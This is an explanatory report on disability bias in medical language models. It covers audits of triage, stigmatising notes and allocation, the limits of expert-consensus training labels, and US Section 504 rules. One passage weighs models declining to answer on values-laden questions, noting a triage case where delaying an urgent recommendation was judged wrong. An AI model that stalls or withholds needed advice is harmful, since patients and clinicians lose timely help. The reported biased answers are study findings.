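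In healthcare, the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% lower than its partner in 56% of pairs for wording, 51% for portrayal and 43% for quality. These figures count only the falls. If scores rose and fell at random, with few ties, roughly half the pairs would show a fall even if the models had no bias. The two tone results, wording and portrayal, are close to that. The quality result is hard to interpret without knowing how many scores rose.

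The paired questions were also not equally difficult. One pair asked how parents can support their children's education at home, first for children in general and then for children with vision impairments. The second question needs specialist knowledge, so a worse answer may reflect missing knowledge more than bias against these children. Some answers did contain clear mistakes, such as one model's suggestion of captions and sign-language interpreters for people with visual impairments. Such an error could leave a patient without usable information, but it wouldn't show that the model rated the patient's life as less valuable.

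*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) used human judges instead of scoring software. Four annotators with experience of disability judged 525 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, without knowing which model had written each one. The 175 prompts covered seven areas of life, including healthcare, and included both everyday questions and deliberate provocations. In the final judgement, 23.6% of answers were harmful. The rate was 32.0% for Llama, 22.9% for Grok and 16.0% for Phi, which is made by Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

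Slurs and open hostility were rare, and stereotyping was the most common fault. In one case, a blind person asked about frying an egg, and the model told them to touch the hot pan. Ordinary safety tests look for toxic language and would miss an answer like that. The annotators disagreed about 27.2% of the answers, and they agreed least about pity. That matters for medicine because a sentence that one disabled reader finds kind may suggest to another that their life is sad.

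Language models do better at some tasks that involve disability. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with comments by trained members of the disability community. Disabled participants agreed equally with both. They preferred the AI's comments, partly for their accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones. However, Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models rated ableist harm as less serious than disabled people did. A model that can explain why a sentence is prejudiced may also make a prejudiced recommendation.

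The test that comes closest to a decision about a disabled person is about employment. In *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 steered people with this diagnosis towards a narrow range of jobs, and concluded that the models underestimate what people with severe mental illness can do. Such underestimates could also distort a medical forecast, but choosing a job is a very different task from allocating a ventilator.

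### Stigmatising language in patients' notes

Doctors often write about patients in ways that suggest doubt, blame or contempt. A doctor might write that a man "is insisting" that his pain is still 10 out of 10, instead of writing that he still has 10/10 pain. Earlier experiments found that doctors who read stigmatising notes chose less intensive treatment.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether language models do the same. They wrote neutral notes about four patients, with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, and then reworded between 1 and 21 passages in each, leaving the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, read 1,920 versions of each case and chose among four treatment plans.

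All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when patient notes contained stigmatising language. Rewording a single sentence changed their choices, and rewording more sentences changed them further. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. The wording mattered far more than the patient's race, age or gender.

The models were reacting partly to differences in content, not only tone. In one neutral note, discomfort limited a test of the patient's movement, while in the stigmatising version the patient made a poor effort. These are different explanations for the same result, so a reader who believes the note has some reason to respond differently. The models also answered with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. When the researchers let the most affected models reason for longer, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Asking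 a model to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding reduced the effect less.

The study did not vary disability, though its fibromyalgia case comes close. Two of the four plans in that case included filling in forms for adjustments at work, and stigmatising language changed the models' choices more than in the other three cases. No experiment described here tested the words that Binkley and colleagues found in disabled patients' notes, such as "feeble" and "childlike". These words would probably have some effect, given how little it took to change the other decisions.

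### What a change in tone means for treatment

Huang and colleagues also had the models complete a questionnaire, designed for clinicians, about liking and respect for each patient. Stigmatising notes lowered the scores in every model and for every condition. The notes affected treatment choices less consistently, and some models' choices barely changed for some conditions. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that a model would recommend less treatment.

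In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, in July 2024. In one pair of questions, a doctor asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain. The model said yes for both a White and a Hispanic patient, but for the Hispanic patient it added advice about culture and fears of addiction. All three palliative care doctors who graded the answers saw bias in this pair.

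The doctors reported bias in 26% of their ratings across 84 such pairs. At least one doctor saw bias in 57% of pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. The fault they marked most often was that an answer might lead to something being withheld from the patient. The pairs varied ethnicity, age and diagnosis, and the study leaves disability to future research. Dementia was one of the diagnoses, but the results do not report it separately.

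The tone of a model's answer can still do harm, because a patient who reads a gloomy answer about life with paralysis may decide against a ventilator, and a bleak summary may sway a tired doctor. To measure this effect, researchers would have to show the answers to patients or doctors and record what they decided. A polite answer doesn't prove equal treatment either, since a model could describe a disabled patient respectfully and still rank them last.

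### Emergency triage

Aljohani and colleagues measured triage decisions directly in their audit. They had the models rate 352 visits to a children's emergency department on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They then added one fact at a time, such as the child's race, insurance, housing or means of arrival, and told the models to ignore anything that did not affect medical urgency.

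Disability was not on the list. The closest items were a psychiatric history and a limited ability to describe symptoms or understand instructions. The table shows how often these facts and their opposites changed the rating given by Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the researchers trained it further on triage cases:

| Added fact | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Retrained model: less urgent | Retrained model: more urgent |
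|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear understanding | 18.5% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Limited understanding | 4.5% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

Patients with limited understanding or a psychiatric history were more likely than their counterparts to move up the queue. If disability had a similar effect, this model would put disabled patients ahead in an emergency department. But the same error could hurt them in a pandemic, because emergency departments see the sickest patients first, while many ventilator protocols gave lower priority to patients with worse organ failure. For example, a model that mistook a home ventilator for a sign of crisis might get the patient seen sooner in an emergency department but denied a ventilator during a shortage.

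Across all the added facts, further training reduced the share of ratings that changed from 16.0% to 5.3%. The retrained model still responded to real emergencies, rating almost 90% of cases as more urgent when the added fact was that the patient was newly confused. Neither size nor medical training guaranteed stable ratings, which changed in about 41% of comparisons for both GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, and MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model.

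The study with GPT-4o mini did not include disability among its 32 topics either. The closest were sentences about living in an assisted facility and often going to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. For about three-quarters of the topics, the favourable and unfavourable sentences led to different average ratings. Aljohani and colleagues also summarise an earlier audit of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, which found unjustified differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity. Triage audits have mostly examined characteristics like these.

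### Choosing who gets a scarce treatment

Before training any models, Dickerson and colleagues compared the choices of nine existing ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people's choices about who should get a kidney in the same cases. When one patient had the better claim in every respect, the models usually agreed with the majority of people. In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting.

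None of the patients was described as disabled, but these priorities would still tend to count against someone whose disability shortens their life or keeps them out of work, even if the model gave no weight to disability itself. A test might miss this if its cases mentioned the disability but not the patient's life expectancy or employment.

The models also rarely chose to flip a coin between the two patients when the researchers allowed it, and did so far less often than people did. A model's firm answer may therefore hide the fact that people are divided on the question.

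*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It tested 12 models on cases in which two patients needed the same kidney and one had damaged their own health, for example by smoking or heavy drinking. The models held that patient responsible about as much as people did, with average scores of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose between the two at random. Models that reasoned for longer, if anything, chose at random more often.

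The difference between the two studies may come from their questions. Hosseini and colleagues described a patient losing a kidney because of past behaviour and asked whether that was fair, which may have prompted the models to object. Their results also show that a model can judge a patient harshly without using that judgement to decide who gets treatment. A model might rate a disabled person's quality of life as low and still give that person an equal chance, but the study did not vary whether patients were disabled.

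Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases in which two defensible courses of action conflicted. The models strongly favoured sharing resources equally over giving more to patients with greater need. Equal sharing would protect disabled patients from a rule that counted their lives for less, but it could fail those who need more, such as extra days on a ventilator. The models also put more weight on fairness when a committee made the decision and more on the patient's wishes when the patient did, so a triage team and a patient could get different advice about the same case.

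In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), language models played characters in a debate about ventilators. One character, a disability-rights advocate, objected that existing impairments inflate SOFA scores. Because the researchers had assigned that point of view, the debate shows that a model can make the argument when told to, but not that it would raise the problem unprompted.

### The missing test

The studies that mentioned disability measured tone, the quality of answers, harmful content or job recommendations. Other studies measured treatment, urgency or allocation, but they varied things such as race, income, wording or past behaviour. No prominent audit has changed only a patient's disability and then asked a language model about intensive care, resuscitation, a place on a transplant list or whether the patient's life was worth living, though a lesser-known study may have done so.

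It is also unclear whether newer models treat disabled patients better. The studies that mentioned disability all tested models from 2025 or earlier and used different questions, so their results don't show a trend. Panda and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate about disability but no better in tone. In the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested, a patient's race and gender had fairly little effect on decisions, but a single stigmatising sentence still changed them. Models that are fair on the characteristics developers usually test may not be fair on disability.

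Researchers could test a language model with the ventilator ranking task that Mor and colleagues gave to doctors and students, in which each paralysed man had an otherwise identical counterpart. They would need to repeat the task many times, shuffling the patients each time, because a model that rarely gives ties might favour whoever is listed first. If the paralysed men still ranked lower on average, the cause would be their paralysis, not their place in the list.

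## Whether training on expert consensus hides a value judgement

Researchers who train or test a medical model have to decide which answers are correct, and they often leave that to clinicians. An expert consensus label combines the judgements of several clinicians, for example by majority vote. Critics worry that this can make doctors' opinions about disabled people's lives look like medical facts.

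### How doctors' agreement becomes the right answer

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians for a test of emergency and outpatient advice. Three of them read each case separately and decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority answer was treated as correct, so a physician outvoted by the other two was marked wrong. GPT-4o matched the majority answer 91.7% of the time, and the physicians themselves matched it 90.5% of the time.

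Chatbot developers use doctors on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers. The company's researchers turn the physicians' comments into rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain or avoid. In one comparison, a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than answers written by other physicians. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so these doctors' idea of a good answer reaches many patients.

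Other researchers compare a model with decisions that doctors made on the ward. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, did this for 398 patients. ChatGPT, which had instructions based on clinical guidelines, agreed with the doctors 87.2% of the time about who could leave intensive care. Two raters who guessed would also agree fairly often, so researchers use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often ChatGPT and the doctors each chose discharge, luck alone would have produced 51.3% agreement:

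kappa = (0.872 − 0.513) ÷ (1 − 0.513) = 0.74

Among borderline patients, kappa fell to 0.34. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors disagree about discharge, so some of the apparent errors may reflect the doctors' inconsistency.

None of these three projects is known to have recruited anyone because they were disabled. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their physicians by degree, country and years of experience, and OpenAI lists countries, languages and specialties. Schoeffer and colleagues report that the 38 experts who reviewed coma patients had to meet two of three criteria: treating over 150 patients after a cardiac arrest, publishing more than three recent papers on the subject, and leading a major study. Surviving a cardiac arrest with a lasting disability was not one of the criteria. Some of the doctors in these projects probably are disabled, but this may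 make little difference, since American doctors with personal experience of disability rated disabled people's quality of life about as low as other doctors did.

### The laundering argument

Laundering, in this context, means presenting a disputed value judgement as a neutral clinical fact by passing it through a technical process. An early version of the worry concerned IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that if such a program's value judgements were "fixed and covert", medicine could drift back towards doctors deciding what was good for patients. Applied to consensus labels and disability, the argument runs:

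1. Some expert labels contain a judgement about the value of a patient's life.
2. People dispute that judgement, including many of the disabled people it concerns.
3. Combining the experts' answers into one label hides the dispute.
4. Scoring a model by its agreement with the same experts can't reveal the judgement.
5. So the model presents a disputed value as a clinical fact.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that people who read the model's output will take it as fact.

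### Facts and values in two kinds of label

Whether a label contains a value judgement depends on the question the experts answered. Suppose a hospital asks doctors whether it would be appropriate to try to restart a patient's heart if it stopped. A doctor might, in effect, reason like this:

net benefit = chance of survival × value of survival − burden of the attempt

Let the burden be 0.1, on a scale where survival in full health is worth 1. One doctor thinks that the patient has an 8% chance of survival and values the patient's life fully. Another puts the chance at 20% but gives the life a value of only 0.4:

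- First doctor: 0.08 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.02
- Second doctor: 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.02

Two doctors may both answer "not appropriate" for different reasons, but the label records only the answer. The first doctor bases it on the patient's chance of survival, and better survival data might change that doctor's mind. The second bases it on a low opinion of the patient's quality of life, which the patient may not share. A model trained on such labels would learn to output "not appropriate" for similar patients, and nobody could tell from its answer whether it reflected the chance of survival or a judgement about quality of life.

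Whether a patient has sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is mostly a factual question. Doctors may disagree about a diagnosis, but later tests will often settle it. The label can still be wrong for a disabled patient, for example if a doctor mistakes a long-standing inability to speak for a sign of brain failure, but staff can correct that error without agreeing on what the patient's life is worth.

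Values come in when someone decides how high the risk must be to set off an alarm. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the risk is above

1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for diagnosing it should be a 20% probability. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) objects to diagnostic programs with built-in thresholds because patients differ in how they weigh these two mistakes.

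The threshold can also make one forecaster look better than another. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model rated fewer of the patients who went on to develop the complication as low-risk, but it also did so for fewer of those who stayed well. It was no better than the specialists at distinguishing the two groups.

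### How much doctors disagree

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes, and kappa for the whole panel was only 0.24. The researchers had selected cases in which values conflicted, so doctors probably agree more often in everyday practice.

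The dispute about disability may be quite different because the main disagreement is between doctors and disabled people. A panel of doctors could be unanimous, and a developer could publish every vote, without any sign that disabled people would object. The third premise is incomplete because the choice of panel members can hide a dispute before anyone combines their answers.

### What a majority vote does to a dispute

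A majority vote hides the value judgement when experts disagree. In Gourabathina and colleagues' method, a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same label.

Larger panels do not solve this. Suppose 60% of all doctors would advise against intensive care for a certain patient. If panels are chosen at random, the majority of a panel of three has a 65% chance of advising against it, and the majority of a panel of 25 has an 85% chance. For a factual question, this is a good reason to use a larger panel, because if each doctor independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 25 will be right 85% of the time. But if the doctors disagree about what the patient's life is worth, a larger panel only identifies the more common view more reliably. Averaging has a similar problem. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, the "average expert" is a meaningless measure if experts disagree because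 they have fundamentally different worldviews.

Language models also tend to repeat the same answer on cases where doctors disagree. Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to 12 models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. In the median case, the doctors' disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors most.

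This doesn't prove that consensus labels made the models so consistent, because the researchers did not control their training. An individual doctor might also give the same answer every time. Most of the models had priorities within the physicians' range, so each of these resembled a fairly ordinary doctor. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another, while patients all over the world may be getting advice from the same model. The models' answers often acknowledged values on both sides, so the dispute was not completely hidden from someone who read the whole answer.

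### Why agreement scores miss shared opinions

If a model learns from doctors who share an opinion, and researchers then test it against those doctors, reproducing the opinion will raise its score. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, for example, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on triage decisions from the university hospital in Bordeaux. Its agreement with the recorded decisions had a kappa of 0.72, within the 0.61 to 0.81 range that other studies report for human experts.

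The researchers then changed only the patient's sex in each record. The model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to rate the female version as less urgent than the male version. In American records, the gap was 2.2 points. These effects are small, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues don't claim that they harmed any patient. But the kappa of 0.72 didn't reveal them, and it wouldn't reveal an opinion about disability that affected the recorded decisions in the same way.

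The premise about scoring therefore holds only for scores based on agreement. A hidden value judgement is hard to detect with those scores, but a paired test like the French team's can find an opinion the experts share, and researchers could also compare the model's output with patients' ratings.

### Whether people take the answer for a fact

The assumption about readers is the least certain part of the argument. A doctor who sees "resuscitation not appropriate" on a screen may treat it as a medical finding. If the screen showed "three of our five doctors advised against resuscitation", the doctor might ask why the other two disagreed. None of the studies described here measured how doctors or patients interpret such messages.

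One could also reply that a model only gives advice and the doctor and patient still decide, which is fair if they know there is a choice to make. But a patient who hears that treatment is not appropriate may not realise that this judgement depends partly on how someone else values their life.

The argument therefore holds for labels like the resuscitation one when developers present them without explanation, but it gives little reason to distrust a well-made sepsis label. Nobody has counted how many labels in use resemble each of these two.

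### Much expert judgement is factual

Defenders of consensus labels can point out that doctors often disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing or ambiguous information accounted for some of this:

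| What the patient's question was like | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Clear, with no real uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Clear, but medicine has no certain answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Better-written cases might therefore remove some of the disagreement without anyone changing their values. Doctors also disagree about factual questions. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists read breast biopsies correctly, by the study's standard, 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for a borderline type of abnormality.

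These results are evidence against treating every disagreement as a conflict of values. But agreement doesn't prove that a view is factual either, as the doctors' shared view of life with a disability shows. A developer has to look at what the experts were asked. HealthBench's grading criteria, for example, are not purely factual. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort them, and a majority vote classed 70.3% as normative, meaning that they called for an evaluation. The models' classifications agreed only moderately, however, and a normative criterion could have nothing to do with disability, such as one about being suitably cautious.

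### Professions can correct themselves

The medical profession can revise a bad standard, and patients can hold the profession to account. One example is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, recount that until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for Black patients. Hospitals began to challenge this in 2020, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without race. NICE acted even faster on frailty scores, changing its advice five days after publication.

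Written standards can also make a model easier to check. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system that picks one of the guidelines nurses already use and works through its questions. The system's accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.47 for a language model that answered directly. If the system gives a disabled caller bad advice, an auditor can look for the question that caused it.

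In each of these cases, critics had something specific to object to. The kidney equation had a term for race, and the frailty guidance had a threshold score. A doctor who votes against intensive care because of a low opinion of the patient's life leaves no such evidence. The reforms are therefore a good reason to write rubrics and publish them with the votes and the raters' reasons, but a weaker defence of labels that record only the winning answer. Even a written guideline doesn't help the public if they can't read it, and a company maintains the telephone system's guidelines commercially.

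### Every label involves values

Replacing expert opinion with another label would not remove values from a model. A developer still has to choose what to predict, such as survival or costs, and that choice reflects a judgement about what matters most. Yu and colleagues argue that values enter every medical model, from the choice of data to how people use the model, and that this was already true of the simple kidney equation.

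All this is correct, but the laundering argument is against concealing a value judgement, not making one. Labels differ in how easy the judgement is to find. With "alive after 30 days", the developer makes one choice about what to measure, which anyone can read in the documentation, and each patient's label is then a matter of record. With "appropriate for intensive care", a rater may make a new value judgement about every patient, and the documentation may contain none of them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* even presents AI as an opportunity to bring values into the open, because judging a model's performance requires people to state what they want from it.

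### Disabled people disagree too

Disabled people disagree about resuscitation and about what makes a life good. Two people with the same spinal injury may want opposite things, and in the Microsoft study, annotators with experience of disability often disagreed about chatbots' answers. A developer who replaced a consensus of doctors with a consensus of disabled people would still be letting a majority overrule a minority.

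This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find a label's correct value by asking a different group. It doesn't justify the doctors' label either, because more disagreement makes any single answer harder to defend. Yu and colleagues note that a person's own valuation of a health outcome may differ from the average in any group, however carefully researchers measure it. The best response is to ask the patient whenever possible. Group opinions are still useful when the patient can't answer, and for checking whether doctors have overlooked something that many disabled people would notice.

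### Predicting facts and leaving values to the patient

A developer could restrict the model to predicting outcomes that can be checked by following up with patients. Before a decision about resuscitation, the model would estimate the chances that the patient's heart restarts, that they leave hospital, and that they regain their previous abilities. The patient would decide whether those chances made the attempt worthwhile. Pioneers of medical decision analysis were already separating probabilities from values in the 1950s. Shared decision-making, which *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes as the recommended approach at the end of life, depends on a similar separation.

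The main drawback is the time required. Someone has to explain the forecasts and listen to the patient, preferably before an emergency, and some patients will need an interpreter or a communication aid. The way a doctor explains a forecast can also reintroduce a low opinion of the patient's life. And the forecasts may underestimate survival if past patients died after doctors limited their treatment.

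### Keeping the spread of opinion

A model could show that 18 of 25 doctors advised against treatment and seven advised in favour, instead of labelling treatment "not appropriate". This requires many more ratings. Chandak and colleagues' panel made 1,250 judgements on 50 cases, 25 times as many as one rating per case would need. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so any disagreement in those cases was an even split.

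Chandak and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect a range of values: present all the reasonable answers, adopt a particular viewpoint on request, or vary its answers to match the proportions in a chosen population. The last method is useful for simulating a survey but would be a strange way to advise a patient. If 72% of doctors opposed treatment, a patient who asked the model once would have a 28% chance of being advised to have it. Showing the whole range makes more sense, although a hurried doctor may look only at the majority answer.

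The range also depends on who took part. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, proposes a large international effort to collect data on how people make decisions such as triage and how they think people should make them. Such data could show where doctors, patients and the public differ, but not whose view should prevail.

### Adding disabled annotators

Disabled annotators may notice assumptions that doctors miss, and the Microsoft study shows that a developer can recruit them. But adding a few people to a panel will rarely change a majority vote. If eight of ten doctors vote against treatment, adding two disabled annotators who vote in favour still leaves the result at 8–4 against. Developers would need to report each group's votes separately, or let disabled annotators help write the question and the rubric before anyone votes.

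A simulation suggests that changing a panel's members may alter the debate more than the result. In *Simulating Ethics*, two panels of six AI characters debated ventilator allocation. The panels shared four members, including a disability-rights advocate. The arguments and some votes differed, but of the four policies, both panels chose the one that ranked patients by prognosis and broke ties with a weighted lottery. Each panel debated only once, and all the characters came from the same language model, so real disabled people might well have had a greater effect.

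Recruiting annotators takes money and time because no small group includes people with every kind of disability. Annotators without medical training can judge whether an answer sounds pitying or assumes a poor quality of life, but they may not be able to tell whether a dose is safe.

### Training on the patient's own goals

McDougall proposed "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. A developer could give the model those goals as an input and use a label that records whether the treatment met them. Success might mean living as long as possible for one patient and going home within a week for another.

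Current models only partly adjust their recommendations to what patients want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on two patient descriptions, with and without statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. But on a scale from 1 (most conservative treatment) to 5 (most aggressive), their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. They moved in the expected direction 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The study was a small pilot with one run per question, and the models scored their own recommendations. It did not train any model on patients' goals, which might work better than mentioning them in a prompt.

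Suitable training data would be hard to find. Basu started with 98,759 notes from health workers, and an automated search found only 69 that were promising for a study of patient preferences. A better search might find more, but most hospitals would probably have to start asking patients about their goals, recording the answers and keeping them up to date.

A model that adapts to one person's values can adapt to someone else's. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short 14-year-old boy and instructed it to take the position of his doctor, his insurer or his parents. A hospital or insurer could give a model similar instructions without telling the patient.

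A group of experts has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food, to disclose a model's usual priorities. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a model whose output is in line with most insurers but not with most patients. Such a label might include scores like Basu's. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 on the aggressiveness scale and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0. One number per model would not be enough, because GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for the heart patient and 3.0 for the cancer patient. The label would warn a hospital that choosing a model also means choosing its priorities, though it would not change the model's advice.

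### Declining to answer

A model could also refuse to answer when the label would depend on someone's opinion of a patient's quality of life. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed 16 triage cases without seeing the official answers. In one, the model had given the official answer, but the clinician thought it was too early to commit to any answer. That case involved a diagnosis that needed time to become clear, rather than a judgement about quality of life, but it shows that a benchmark can reward a model for answering when it should wait. In another case, the clinician thought the patient needed an urgent recommendation and that it was wrong to delay it.

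Even when the question is about values, there is a drawback if a model gives no answer, because the hospital still has to make a decision. A doctor with the same low opinion of the patient's life may then decide alone, and nobody will be able to audit the reasoning.

Withholding a judgement would usually be a mistake in a sepsis model, and a consensus of doctors, checked against later test results, seems a reasonable training label if hospitals can adjust the alarm threshold. For resuscitation, a better design would forecast survival and recovery, include a question about what the patient wants, and give no verdict on whether saving the patient is "appropriate". If the patient can't answer and nobody knows their wishes, the model could show the range of opinion among doctors and among people who live with the condition, as long as the two groups are reported separately.

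## What the law forbids and what it makes developers disclose

A hospital in the United States may not refuse treatment based on a judgement that a disabled patient's life is worth less, whether that judgement comes from a person, a score or a program. The law regulates the developers of such programs much less, and the federal government is about to drop its main requirement that they explain their work.

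### The ban on treatment decisions based on bias

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in force since 8 July 2024, explains how this prohibition applies to medicine. HHS (2024) cites an appeals court decision that Medicare and Medicaid payments count as federal money, so the rule covers almost every hospital. It applies to hospitals that use a company's software even if the company itself receives no federal money and is therefore not covered.

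Blumberg's *The 504 Regulations Now Explicitly Prohibit Healthcare Discrimination Based on Disability* lists three forbidden reasons for denying or limiting treatment: bias or stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will burden other people, and a belief that a disabled person's life has "lesser value than the life of a person without a disability" or is not worth living.

The rule also covers treatment for an illness separate from the patient's disability. If a hospital would offer intensive care for pneumonia to a comparable patient without a disability, it can't withhold that care because the patient has a spinal injury. Doctors may still refuse a treatment that is unlikely to work, as long as they rely on medical evidence and not on one of the forbidden reasons.

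This distinction separates the two doctors in the earlier example, who both judged resuscitation "not appropriate". The first thought the patient was unlikely to survive, which could be a lawful reason. The second placed a low value on the patient's life, and if that was because of a disability, refusing treatment for that reason would break the rule.

### Which uses of QALYs remain lawful

A separate provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), concerns measures and tools that treat extra years of life as worth less because a person is disabled. Organisations may not use them to refuse someone a service or to give that person a worse chance of getting it. The ban also applies to tools used under a contract or licence, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying a score from a vendor. The text does not mention algorithms, but the ACLU, a civil liberties group,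 reads it as covering algorithmic measures that devalue disabled people's lives.

Suppose a hospital ranked the two 45-year-olds with pneumonia by QALYs, and the patient with the spinal injury lost a bed as a result. The hospital would almost certainly have broken the rule. But the rule leaves room for other uses of QALYs:

- Research: economists can calculate QALYs if nobody uses the results to limit care. Families USA (2024), a health consumer group, noted this exception when it commented on the draft rule.
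- Improvements in quality of life: the ban concerns the value of living longer, so it does not directly prevent an insurer from using utility weights to compare two migraine drugs that leave length of life unchanged.
- Measures that credit added years equally: Families USA asked HHS to confirm that organisations could keep using one of these, the equal value of life years measure.

GRACE, the risk-adjusted measure described earlier, is harder to classify because it assigns less value to the survival of newly disabled patients. A court could well decide that this discounts life extension because of disability.

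Some disability lawyers think the law should go further. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund argued in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using QALYs is unlawful even alongside an equal-value measure. That paper predates the rule, which does not adopt such a broad ban.

Congress has also restricted QALYs directly:

| Law | Who must comply | What it forbids |
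|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act (2010) | Medicare, and a national institute that funds research comparing treatments | Using cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold |
| Inflation Reduction Act (2022) | Medicare, when it negotiates drug prices | Treating longer life for elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as worth less |
| Section 504 rule (2024) | Organisations that receive money from HHS | Using a measure that discounts life extension because of disability to limit services |

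AAFA (2023), an American foundation for people with asthma and allergies, points out that the limit in the Affordable Care Act covers more than life extension. In that respect it is broader than the Section 504 rule, but it applies only to thresholds, and only to Medicare and the institute. A hospital's own triage model would therefore fall under the Section 504 rule alone.

### Changes to the Section 504 rule since 2024

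As of December 2026, the rule's provisions on treatment decisions and value measures are unchanged.

The most serious threat came from a lawsuit by Texas and 16 other states, which asked a federal court to strike down the entire rule. Five states remained in the case when they settled with HHS. Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) asked the judge to remove only the provisions on integration, which required organisations to serve disabled people in the community where appropriate, rather than in institutions. The judge agreed on 23 September 2026. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the removed provisions, which do not include those on medical treatment or value assessment. The decision applies in every state, according to the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026).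 The judge dismissed the states' other claims "without prejudice", so the states could bring them again.

HHS made two other changes in 2026. In May it postponed the deadlines for accessible websites and apps by a year, to May 2027 for larger organisations and May 2028 for those with fewer than 15 employees. On 30 October it finalised a rule, proposed in December 2025, that gender dysphoria without a physical cause is not a disability under Section 504. DREDF (2026) condemned the rule, arguing that HHS cannot change a law passed by Congress. The rule could greatly affect patients with gender dysphoria, but it does not change what hospitals may do to patients with other disabilities.

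### The duty to check decision support tools

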